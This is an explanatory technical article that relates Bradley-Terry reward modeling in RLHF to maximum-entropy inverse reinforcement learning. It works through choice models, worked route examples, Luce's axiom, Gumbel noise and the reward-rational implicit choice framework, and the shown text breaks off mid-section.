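# Bradley-Terry reward modeling as Boltzmann-rational inverse reinforcement learning

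## Two ways of learning a reward from people

Reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning are two methods for inferring, from what people choose and do, a function that scores how good an outcome is. Engineers want such functions for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward is easy to define in chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but most tasks come without a score. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, Rawat and Rust (2026) use an example from Christiano and colleagues (2017) to show that the theory of reinforcement learning gives no guidance on which reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

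In reward modeling for language models, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person does the task, and an analyst infers a reward that would explain the behavior. Both methods commonly assume that the person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. Current authors disagree about whether this shared assumption makes reward modeling a form of IRL.

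### The vocabulary

Both methods describe a task as a series of decisions. A *state* is the situation in which a decision is made, and an *action* is one of the options available there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies these terms to text generation with a small example. The state is the text so far, "The color of the sky". The action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), here "is", and the next state is the old text with that token added. A second action, "blue", finishes the sentence. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions, which for a language model means the prompt followed by the complete response. The example has no reward. Text generation has no built-in equivalent of winning a game, so the reward has to come from data.

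Suppose a driver is crossing a city and the reward for each street is minus the number of minutes it takes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so three streets of 2, 1 and 4 minutes give a return of −7. Some problems multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ per step; with γ = 0.9, the same drive has a return of −2 − 0.9 − 3.24 = −6.14. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the driver might turn left at a certain junction half the time and right half the time. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

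The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. If the trip takes 6 more minutes on average after turning left and 10 after turning right, the Q-values are −6 and −10. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the policy would take in that state. If the policy turns left and right equally often, the average is −8, so turning left has an advantage of 2 and turning right has an advantage of −2.

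Two formulas turn values into probabilities of choice. The *softmax* takes a list of values $v_1, v_2, \dots$, exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

The softmax turns values of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A person who chooses with these probabilities is *Boltzmann-rational*. They are most likely to choose the best option, and they make fewer mistakes as the gap between options grows. The term doesn't specify whether the values are returns, Q-values or advantages, so anyone using it has to say which. The *logistic function*, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns a single number, typically the difference between two scores, into a probability. Differences of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88%.

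Finally, *maximum likelihood* means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and we model the probability of preferring A as the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that difference is then about 1.

### Learning from comparisons

Reward modeling is one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model.

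In the middle step, a developer samples two responses to a prompt $x$, and an annotator reads both and picks one. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, one response might explain the scattering of sunlight while the other claims that the sky reflects the sea. The record contains the prompt, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, but no score or reason for the choice. The developer repeats this for a large number of prompts.

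The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the network's internal representation of the last token into one number, $r(x, y)$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, the book's chapter on this step, gives the standard loss for one comparison:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss, which is the negative log of that probability, is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, which amounts to a maximum-likelihood fit. Developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

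Some developers collect rankings instead of single comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, labelers ranked $K$ responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

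Once the reward model is trained, the developer freezes it and trains the language model, which is now the policy, to produce responses that score well. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The annotators are no longer involved at this stage, so their preferences affect the language model only through the learned score.

Collecting comparisons takes less effort than having annotators write ideal responses, as Sun and van der Schaar point out. Writing an ideal response is slow and mentally taxing, and people are often better at telling which of two answers is good than at producing a good one themselves.

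### Learning from demonstrations

IRL infers a reward from behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its data are logs of people acting, which record states and actions but not the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives as typical cases a marketing analyst who has customers' coupon redemptions and purchase histories, and an engineer who has recordings of expert pilots flying a helicopter.

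Imitation learning skips the reward and trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state. This is often simpler, but a reward is often a far more compact description of what someone is doing, an argument Rawat and Rust quote from the founding IRL paper. A reward may also remain useful when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, knowing that a driver dislikes hills and heavy traffic helps predict her new route more than a log of her past turns would.

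Demonstrations alone do not determine a reward. A driver who takes the long way round may like the scenery, hate left turns, or have missed her exit. To infer a reward from behavior, the analyst has to assume something about how rewards produce behavior. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats decisions as the outcome of maximizing a reward or utility, a structural assumption that IRL shares with related models in economics. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) IRL, the version that matters most for the comparison with reward modeling, assumes that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return, so trajectories with higher returns are more likely, but every trajectory has some chance.

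To fit the reward, the analyst describes each street by a few features, such as length, gradient and traffic, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The analyst guesses some weights, works out which routes a driver with those weights would take (itself a planning problem), and compares the prediction with the log. If the recorded drivers climb fewer hills than the predicted ones, the analyst lowers the weight on hills. The adjustments continue until the recorded and predicted drivers match in average total distance, climbing and traffic. The resulting weights are also the maximum-likelihood weights.

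Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the inferred reward improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust call this work the largest published application of IRL that they know of.

### Where the methods come from

The comparison rule is much older than either procedure. Bradley and Terry (1952) gave each item a positive strength and set the probability that one item beats another equal to the first item's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4. Reward modelers write each strength as the exponential of a score, which gives the logistic form in the loss above.

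Ng and Russell (2000) introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), according to Rawat and Rust, both to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward that an engineer could use to build an agent that behaves well in a given domain. Many rewards fit the same behavior, so Ng and Russell looked for one under which the expert outperforms every alternative policy by a margin.

Margin methods require demonstrators to beat every alternative, but real demonstrators are noisy and sometimes wrong. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) replaced the margin with the exponential model of MaxEnt IRL and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Economists had independently developed very similar mathematics, called dynamic discrete choice, to predict how people would respond to policies no government had tried.

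Christiano and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, asked which clip they preferred, trained a reward model on the answers, and used that model to train the agent. Later researchers applied the approach to language models, first for tasks such as summarization and instruction following, and it became widely known with ChatGPT.

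### Is reward modeling a kind of IRL?

Zhu and colleagues make the boldest mathematical claim, that they "unify" RLHF and MaxEnt IRL. They base it on the fact that in both problems they assume the person chooses by the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule from pairs to longer lists, and the natural estimator is maximum likelihood. Their analysis of how fast the estimate improves with more comparisons also gives an error bound for MaxEnt IRL, which they describe as the first of its kind. They still treat the two as different procedures, noting that in IRL the analyst only observes what a person did and never asks for a comparison.

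Sun and van der Schaar reach a similar verdict by a looser test. They write that RLHF "can be viewed" as an IRL method because it infers preferences or underlying objectives from human feedback, a test broad enough to cover nearly any method that learns a goal from people. They extend this view to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. However, the same paper's table of problem settings lists preference-based reinforcement learning separately from inverse reinforcement learning. In both settings the reward is learned rather than given, but the first learns it from preferences and the second from behavior. Their description of IRL also says that maximizing the learned reward should reproduce the behavior in the dataset. Comparisons do not obviously meet this condition, because an annotator's behavior consists of picking between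 answers, which chatbots are not trained to do.

Lambert calls reward modeling "closely related" to IRL. He considers the high-level problem the same, since both approximate a reward function from evidence about what someone wants, but he sees the implementations and the focus of the work as entirely different. He gives this difference as the reason people often treat the two as separate fields.

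In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the economist Rawat (2026) writes that RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense". He takes the goal of IRL to be rationalizing observed behavior, whereas he sees RLHF as a forward problem with two stages: fitting a reward to people's judgments, then finding the policy that scores highest on it. He therefore covers RLHF in this survey and IRL in the one he co-wrote with Rust. He does not object to the statistics, though. In the same chapter, he identifies the reward-modeling loss as the maximum-likelihood fit of a choice model and traces a line from economists' models of noisy choice through MaxEnt IRL to Direct Preference Optimization.

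So the disagreement is less about the formula than about what else has to match before the name applies. It is more useful to ask which other parts of IRL also apply to reward modeling, if it shares the likelihood of MaxEnt IRL. IRL practitioners solve a planning problem at every step of the fit, and they have theorems about how much of a reward the data can reveal. They also make an assumption about what the demonstrator was evaluating, expect an agent trained on the inferred reward to act like the demonstrator, and have studied what happens when their model of the demonstrator is false.

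## One choice rule behind both losses

Suppose a person picks one option from a set $\mathcal{C}$, the *choice set*, and each option $c$ has a value $r(c)$ to them. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, they pick $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ controls how closely choice follows value. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and in the limit $\beta \to \infty$ they always pick the best option. The denominator, a sum over every option in the choice set, is the *partition function*. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write comparisons and demonstrations as this one formula with different choice sets. The choice set for a comparison is the two trajectories shown, and for a demonstration it is every trajectory the person could have produced.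 In both cases the value of an option is the trajectory's return, which for a language model is the single score of a complete response.

A driver choosing among four routes is an example small enough to compute by hand. Each mile along the river adds 1 to the return, each hill subtracts 1, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Route | River miles | Hills | Return | $e^{\text{return}}$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
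| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.083 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.083 |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column.

### Deriving the losses

The loss for one observed choice is the negative log of its probability:

$$-\log P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = -\beta r(c) + \log \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}$$

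Raising the value of the chosen option lowers the loss, and raising the value of any other option in the set increases it.

Now let the choice set contain only a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the choice rule by $e^{\beta r(y_c)}$ gives

$$P(y_c \mid \{y_c, y_r\}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y_c)}}{e^{\beta r(y_c)} + e^{\beta r(y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(y_c) - r(y_r))}} = \sigma\big(\beta (r(y_c) - r(y_r))\big)$$

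With $\beta = 1$, the negative log of this is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to train reward models. Setting $\beta$ to 1 doesn't restrict the fit, because $\beta$ and $r$ enter only as a product. An annotator with $\beta = 2$ and scores half as large would choose with the same probabilities, so the reward model learns $\beta r$. For routes A and B, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2 - 1) = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313.

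For a demonstration, let the choice set be $\mathcal{T}(s_0)$, all the trajectories that begin in the start state $s_0$, and write $R(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$. The loss becomes

$$-\log P(\tau \mid s_0) = -\beta R(\tau) + \log \sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{T}(s_0)} e^{\beta R(\tau')}$$

This is the loss of MaxEnt IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gave the path probability in this form, with $\beta$ included in the reward weights. The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If transitions are random, the driver can't choose a whole trajectory outright, and the formula needs a correction. Text generation meets the assumption because adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text.

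A demonstration of route A has a loss of 0.494, compared with 0.313 for choosing A over B. The driver takes either A or B with probability 0.835 and, given that it is one of the two, takes A with probability 0.731. The product is 0.610, and taking negative logs turns it into a sum of losses, 0.181 + 0.313 = 0.494. So a demonstration of A contains the comparison with B, plus the information that the driver passed over C and D.

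The Plackett-Luce model applies the same rule to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of softmax choices. The person picks a favorite from all $K$ options, then a favorite from the $K - 1$ that remain, and so on. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability 0.610 × 0.576 × 0.5 = 0.176. With $K = 2$, Plackett-Luce is the Bradley-Terry model. Zhu and colleagues observe that it is MaxEnt IRL if the options are all the trajectories from a start state and the analyst sees only the top-ranked one.

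Splitting a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives a different likelihood. The six pairwise probabilities for A, B, C, D multiply to 0.152 rather than 0.176. The product treats the six comparisons as separate judgments, so it assigns some probability to cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no ranking can contain. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimators converge on the true weights if Plackett-Luce holds, but the full ranking likelihood has smaller variance in large samples. In their simulations with up to 500 samples, it also had lower error for rankings of four and nine items, with a wider margin for nine.

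### One gradient for both

Suppose the value is linear in some features, $r(c) = \theta \cdot f(c)$. In the route example, $f$ lists river miles and hills, and the weights $\theta$ are 1 and −1. To see how a fit adjusts the weights, differentiate the log-probability of a choice:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \beta f(c) - \frac{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta \theta \cdot f(c')}\, \beta f(c')}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta \theta \cdot f(c')}} = \beta \Big( f(c) - \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} P(c' \mid \mathcal{C})\, f(c') \Big)$$

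The gradient of the log-likelihood is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of the chosen option and the expected features under the model. The derivation holds for a choice set of any size, so it covers both comparisons and demonstrations.

The choice set still affects what we can learn from an observation. Over all four routes, the model's expected values are 1.75 river miles and 0.31 hills. Route A has 2 river miles and no hills, so a demonstration of A gives a gradient of 0.25 on the river weight and −0.31 on the hill weight. In a comparison of A with B, the expected values are 2 river miles and 0.27 hills, so choosing A gives a gradient of 0 on the river weight and −0.27 on the hill weight. Both routes follow the river for two miles, so the comparison gives no information about how much the driver likes the river.

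With two options and a probability $p$ on the chosen one, the gradient simplifies to $\beta (1 - p)\big(f(y_c) - f(y_r)\big)$, which is the gradient of logistic regression on feature differences. The factor $1 - p$ scales the update, so the weights change more when the choice was surprising and barely change when the model predicted it with near certainty.

### The maximum-entropy view

Ziebart and colleagues asked which probability distribution over routes would reproduce the average features of the recorded trips, rather than starting from a noisy chooser. Usually many distributions do. If a driver's trips average 1.75 river miles and 0.31 hills, the probabilities in the table fit, but so do 57% for A, 31% for B, 12% for D and zero for C. To choose among the candidates, they used a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to take the distribution with the highest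 *entropy*, $H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau)$, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The table's probabilities have an entropy of 1.05, compared with 0.94 for the alternative, which assumes that the driver never takes C even though the averages don't support that.

The softmax then comes out of the optimization. Let $\tilde f$ be the average features of the recorded trips. The problem is to maximize $H(P)$ subject to two constraints: the expected features must equal $\tilde f$, and the probabilities must sum to 1. With multipliers $\theta$ for the features and $\mu$ for the sum, the Lagrangian is

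$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau) + \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \mu \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $\log P(\tau) = \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \mu - 1$, so $P(\tau)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}$. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights (with $\beta$ absorbed into them). Substituting this solution back into the Lagrangian leaves

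$$\log \sum_\tau e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)} - \theta \cdot \tilde f$$

which is the average MaxEnt IRL loss over the recorded trips. Minimizing it is the *dual* of maximizing the entropy, so the two problems have the same solution. The gradient confirms this, since it is zero exactly when expected and observed features match.

Matching the average features of the driver's routes guarantees that the model's routes have the same average return under any linear reward on those features, including the driver's real one. Ziebart and colleagues matched 22 feature counts for Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. A margin-based method scored 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%.

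Comparisons have a dual too, with one distribution per pair. For comparison $i$ between $a_i$ and $b_i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the annotator picks $a_i$. Now maximize the sum of the entropies of all these two-way choices, on the condition that the expected features of the picks, summed over the dataset, equal the features of the actual picks:

$$\sum_i \big[p_i f(a_i) + (1 - p_i) f(b_i)\big] = \sum_i f(\text{chosen}_i)$$

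Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$\log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} = \theta \cdot \big(f(a_i) - f(b_i)\big)$$

so $p_i$ is the logistic function of the score difference, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The duality belongs to a whole class of models, the exponential families, as Rawat and Rust note, so it is no coincidence that it turns up on both sides.

Suppose someone compares A with B 100 times and picks A 73 times. The picks average 0.27 hills, so the model must give B a probability of 0.27, which makes the hill weight about −1. Both routes have two river miles, so the river constraint holds for any probabilities the model assigns, and the river weight could be anything. Comparing A with D, which differ by two river miles and no hills, would determine the river weight.

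The guarantee for comparisons is correspondingly narrower. A chooser who picked a response from each displayed pair with the fitted probabilities would obtain the same average features as the annotators, and hence the same average reward. This covers only choices between displayed responses, not the responses a language model writes after training on the score.

Both fits can also fail when the data always favor the same option. If A wins all 100 comparisons with B, the constraint requires a probability of 1, which no finite weight can produce, so the hill weight diverges to minus infinity. The same happens in MaxEnt IRL if every recorded trip follows route A. Zhu and colleagues prevent this in their analysis by restricting the size of the weights.

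### What remains for a neural reward

Modern reward models are neural networks, and so are the rewards in much of recent IRL. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 paper, moved away from the weighted sum of hand-picked features on the grounds that linear models are too limited. The likelihood made this easy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present IRL as maximum likelihood for exactly this reason: the loss accepts any differentiable function as the reward. Its gradient keeps its form, with the gradient of the reward in place of the features:

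$$\nabla_\theta \log P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \beta \Big( \nabla_\theta r_\theta(c) - \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} P(c' \mid \mathcal{C})\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(c') \Big)$$

The entropy problem doesn't extend as well to a neural network, because it requires a list of features before the fit begins, and a network learns its features during training. The parameters are then no longer multipliers on fixed constraints. The loss is also no longer convex, so training can end at a point that isn't the best fit.

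The final scoring layer, which is typically linear, still has a property close to feature matching. If the rest of the network is frozen after training, fitting this layer is ordinary logistic regression on the network's internal representation of each response. When the layer's gradient is zero, the average representation of the chosen responses equals the average under the model's choice probabilities. Zhu and colleagues treat the lower layers as frozen to make their theory tractable, although they point out that InstructGPT's developers could also train those layers. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data, so the match is probably only approximate in practice.

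Another property needs no features at all. For any function $r$,

$$\log \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')} = \max_P \Big\{ \beta \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} P(c')\, r(c') + H(P) \Big\}$$

and the softmax is the distribution that attains the maximum. The loss for a choice $c$ is this maximum minus $\beta r(c)$. Fitting a neural reward therefore still means looking for a function under which the observed choices come close to the best trade-off between value and randomness.

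### From many options to two, and back

A softmax over a large set of options implies the Bradley-Terry formula for every pair in the set. When the driver chooses among all four routes, route A makes up 0.610/(0.610 + 0.225) = 0.731 of the trips on A or B. The partition function cancels in this ratio, so the share doesn't depend on which other routes exist.

Annotators, however, don't choose among all possible responses and then have most of their choices filtered out. They see two responses and pick one. For the filtered choices to predict those real comparisons, the odds of A against B must stay the same when C and D disappear. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this his *choice axiom* in 1959: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The rule that opened the section has the axiom built in, because it uses the same $r$ and $\beta$ for every choice set. (People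 break the axiom in some situations.)

The axiom also makes the reverse trip possible. Suppose the data contain only comparisons with route D. A beats D 88.1% of the time, which is odds of 7.39 to 1. B beats D at odds of 2.72 to 1, and C and D are even. By the axiom, these odds still hold when all four routes are available, so the four probabilities must be in the ratio 7.39 : 2.72 : 1 : 1. Dividing by the total gives 0.610 for A, the softmax value, without anyone having watched a four-way choice. The general proof has the same steps. Fix a reference option $d$, let $v(c)$ be the odds of $c$ against $d$, and the axiom gives

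$$P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{v(c)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} v(c')}$$

as long as every option has some chance. Writing $v(c) = e^{\beta r(c)}$ recovers the choice rule. Rankings require one more assumption, that people build them from the top down by repeated choice. Luce's axiom and his ranking postulate together imply the Plackett-Luce model, as Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen recall in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*.

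Without the axiom, pairwise data don't determine choice probabilities among three or more options. A driver who can compare only two routes at a time might run a knockout, with A against B, C against D, and then the two winners against each other. If every comparison follows Bradley-Terry exactly, the driver chooses A with probability 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644, whereas softmax gives 0.610. If the first round instead pits A against C and B against D, the probability is 0.679. Even unlimited pairwise data couldn't distinguish these two drivers from each other or from the softmax chooser.

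### Gumbel noise and the economists' version

Luce's axiom describes a pattern in choices but not the mechanism behind it, which *random utility* models supply. In these models, a person perceives each option's value with an error, $U(c) = r(c) + \varepsilon(c)$, and picks the option with the highest perceived value. The choice probabilities follow a softmax if the errors are independent draws from a *Gumbel* distribution (also called the double exponential or type 1 extreme value distribution) with scale $1/\beta$. This distribution has a long right tail, and its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-\beta x})$.

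To derive the softmax, suppose option $c$ has perceived value $u$ and multiply the density of that event by the probability that every other option falls below $u$. Then add up over all $u$, writing $S = \sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}$:

$$P(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta e^{-\beta(u - r(c))} \exp\big(-S e^{-\beta u}\big)\, du = e^{\beta r(c)} \int_0^\infty e^{-S t}\, dt = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{S}$$

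The middle step substitutes $t = e^{-\beta u}$. Under this interpretation, $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise scale, so a more careful annotator has a higher $\beta$.

With pairs, though, the Gumbel distribution isn't the only one that works. Yellott (1977) proved this in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their errors. Two independent Gumbel errors have a logistic difference, which gives Bradley-Terry, but other errors have the same difference. A simple case is the Gumbel distribution in mirror image, with its long tail on the left. Under ordinary Gumbel noise, a poor route occasionally looks wonderful. Under mirrored noise, a good route occasionally looks terrible. The pairwise probabilities are identical, but with four routes on offer the choices come apart:

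| Chooser | A over B | A of four | B of four | C of four | D of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel noise (softmax) | 0.731 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Mirrored Gumbel noise | 0.731 | 0.682 | 0.229 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Knockout, A–B and C–D first | 0.731 | 0.644 | 0.197 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

Yellott also showed that the ambiguity disappears for the softmax with three options, because among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies Luce's axiom for choices among three. Other noise distributions can remain ambiguous with more options. According to *A note on equivalent Thurstone models*, for any number of options $n$, there are two different noise models that agree on all choices among $n$ options but disagree on choices among $n + 1$. A reward-model developer could therefore check for Gumbel noise using rankings of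 three or more responses, but not using pairs alone.

Some reward modelers now model the noise directly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 2026 paper, still treats the Bradley-Terry loss as standard in reward models, but replaces the single score for each response with a full distribution over quality. It derives Bradley-Terry as the special case in which scores are Gumbel-distributed, and argues that this case cannot represent annotators who fall into two camps. The paper claims accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Part of the gain may come from the base networks, which also differ between the models compared.

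Economists derived the softmax from Gumbel noise decades before reward models existed. McFadden (1973) used it for single choices. Rust (1987) extended it to sequences of decisions by adding a new Gumbel error to every action at every step, an approach known as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust explain that this is manageable because the expected value of the best option, errors included, is $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ before its error.

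This leads back to MaxEnt IRL when dynamics are deterministic and returns undiscounted. Say the driver first turns left, toward A and B, or right, toward C and D. The left branch is worth $\log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.31$ and the right branch $\log(e^0 + e^0) = 0.69$. The driver therefore turns left with probability 0.835 and then picks A over B with probability 0.731, which multiplies to 0.610 again. In general, if $V(s)$ is the expected value of the best option in state $s$, each action has probability

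$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{\beta (r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))}$$

Multiplying the choice probabilities along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves $e^{\beta (R(\tau) - V(s_0))}$, the softmax over whole trajectories. Making a noisy choice at each step therefore produces the same trajectory probabilities as making one noisy choice among complete trajectories.

Economists interpret the noise differently, however. In dynamic discrete choice, people choose optimally given errors $\varepsilon$ that they see and the analyst doesn't, so their choices look random to the analyst. IRL researchers usually treat the randomness as imperfection or as a taste for varied behavior, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any reason to care about the entropy of their own choices. Similarly, an annotator who prefers the answer the reward model scored lower may have misread it, or may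 have noticed a factual error in the other answer that its score doesn't reflect, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats both cases alike.

### What maximum entropy leaves open

Jaynes's route to the softmax makes no claim about how people choose. It tells the analyst which distribution to adopt given a few averages, and Gleave and Toyer mention a formal defense of it: the maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest expected log loss if an adversary gets to pick the true distribution from those that fit. (Jeon and colleagues put a person back into the argument by deriving the softmax for someone who settles for a nearly optimal option.)

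The maximum-entropy derivation makes no claim about people, so it doesn't link choices from different sets. The entropy problems for comparisons and for trajectories are separate, and each has its own multipliers. For the knockout driver who starts with A against B and C against D, comparisons between routes give weights of 1 per river mile and −1 per hill, while a MaxEnt fit to the same driver's trips gives about 1.02 and −1.15. Both are correct maximum-likelihood fits with unlimited data, but the rewards differ. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the same values and the same noise govern choices between two options and choices among all of them. That requires Luce's axiom or a noise model that implies it, not just a shared loss formula.

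## The reward-rational implicit choice framework

People reveal what they want from a machine in many ways besides comparing options and demonstrating behavior. For example, they push a robot's arm aside, switch the robot off or praise it. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as noisy choices from different sets of options, and assume that the same reward underlies them all. They call the choices *implicit* because the person usually doesn't see a list of options.

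### Options and what they stand for

To interpret a piece of feedback, the analyst must supply a choice set $\mathcal{C}$ and a *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option in $\mathcal{C}$ to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. The mapping is needed because the reward is defined on trajectories, not on button presses or sentences. For example, "Avoid the rug" could map to the uniform distribution over all trajectories that stay off the rug.

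$R(\psi(c))$ is the expected return of the trajectories that option $c$ stands for. The choice rule is the same softmax as before, applied to this value for each option, so $P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) \propto e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}$.

In the limit of perfect rationality ($\beta \to \infty$), a choice becomes a set of inequalities:

$$R(\psi(c)) \geq R(\psi(c')) \quad \text{for all } c' \in \mathcal{C}$$

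When the reward is linear in features, each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a boundary. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) starts from constraints like these. It defines each piece of feedback by the set of rewards compatible with it, and combines several pieces by keeping the rewards compatible with all of them.

### Five kinds of feedback

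| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned trajectory |
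| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's trajectory for +1, the trajectory the person expected for −1 |

Corrections need the most elaborate grounding. If someone pushes a robot arm 10 cm to the left at one instant, taking the push literally gives a path with a spike, which isn't what the person wants. The grounding instead spreads the displacement over the moments before and after the push, and keeps the start and end of the path fixed. The choice set contains every possible push, including none, so the analyst also learns from the fact that the person didn't push further.

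The push can also be read as an ordinary comparison, with a choice set containing only the old path and the improved one. The analyst then learns only that the new path is better. Jeon and colleagues list this reading separately, as "improvement". The recording of the push does not determine which of the two choice sets is right.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to a door, and someone presses its off button just before the rug. Reaching the door has a reward of 2, standing still has a reward of 0, and crossing the rug has a reward of either −1 or −4. Stopping therefore has a return of 0, while carrying on would have had a return of 1 or −2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a press is $\sigma(0 - 1) = 0.269$ if the rug's reward is −1 and $\sigma(0 + 2) = 0.881$ if it is −4. Both trajectories are identical up to the press, so the rewards before it cancel and the press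 is evidence only about the rewards that would have come after it.

The grounding for reward and punishment is based on studies in which people judged a robot relative to their expectations. The probability of praise is $\sigma(\beta(R(\tau_{\text{robot}}) - R(\tau_{\text{expected}})))$, so a clumsy robot can earn praise by being less clumsy than the person expected. As with the off button, the choice set has two members, so this is the Bradley-Terry model. However, the analyst has to guess what the person expected, whereas in an ordinary comparison both trajectories are recorded.

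The choice set matters for language too. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Modeling the instruction as a choice among possible instructions captures this inference, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning.

### A chooser who settles for good enough

To explain why a softmax should describe someone who reaches for an off button, Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which people with limited time and attention accept an option that is good enough. They formalize this by assuming that the person's expected reward is $\varepsilon$ below the best available.

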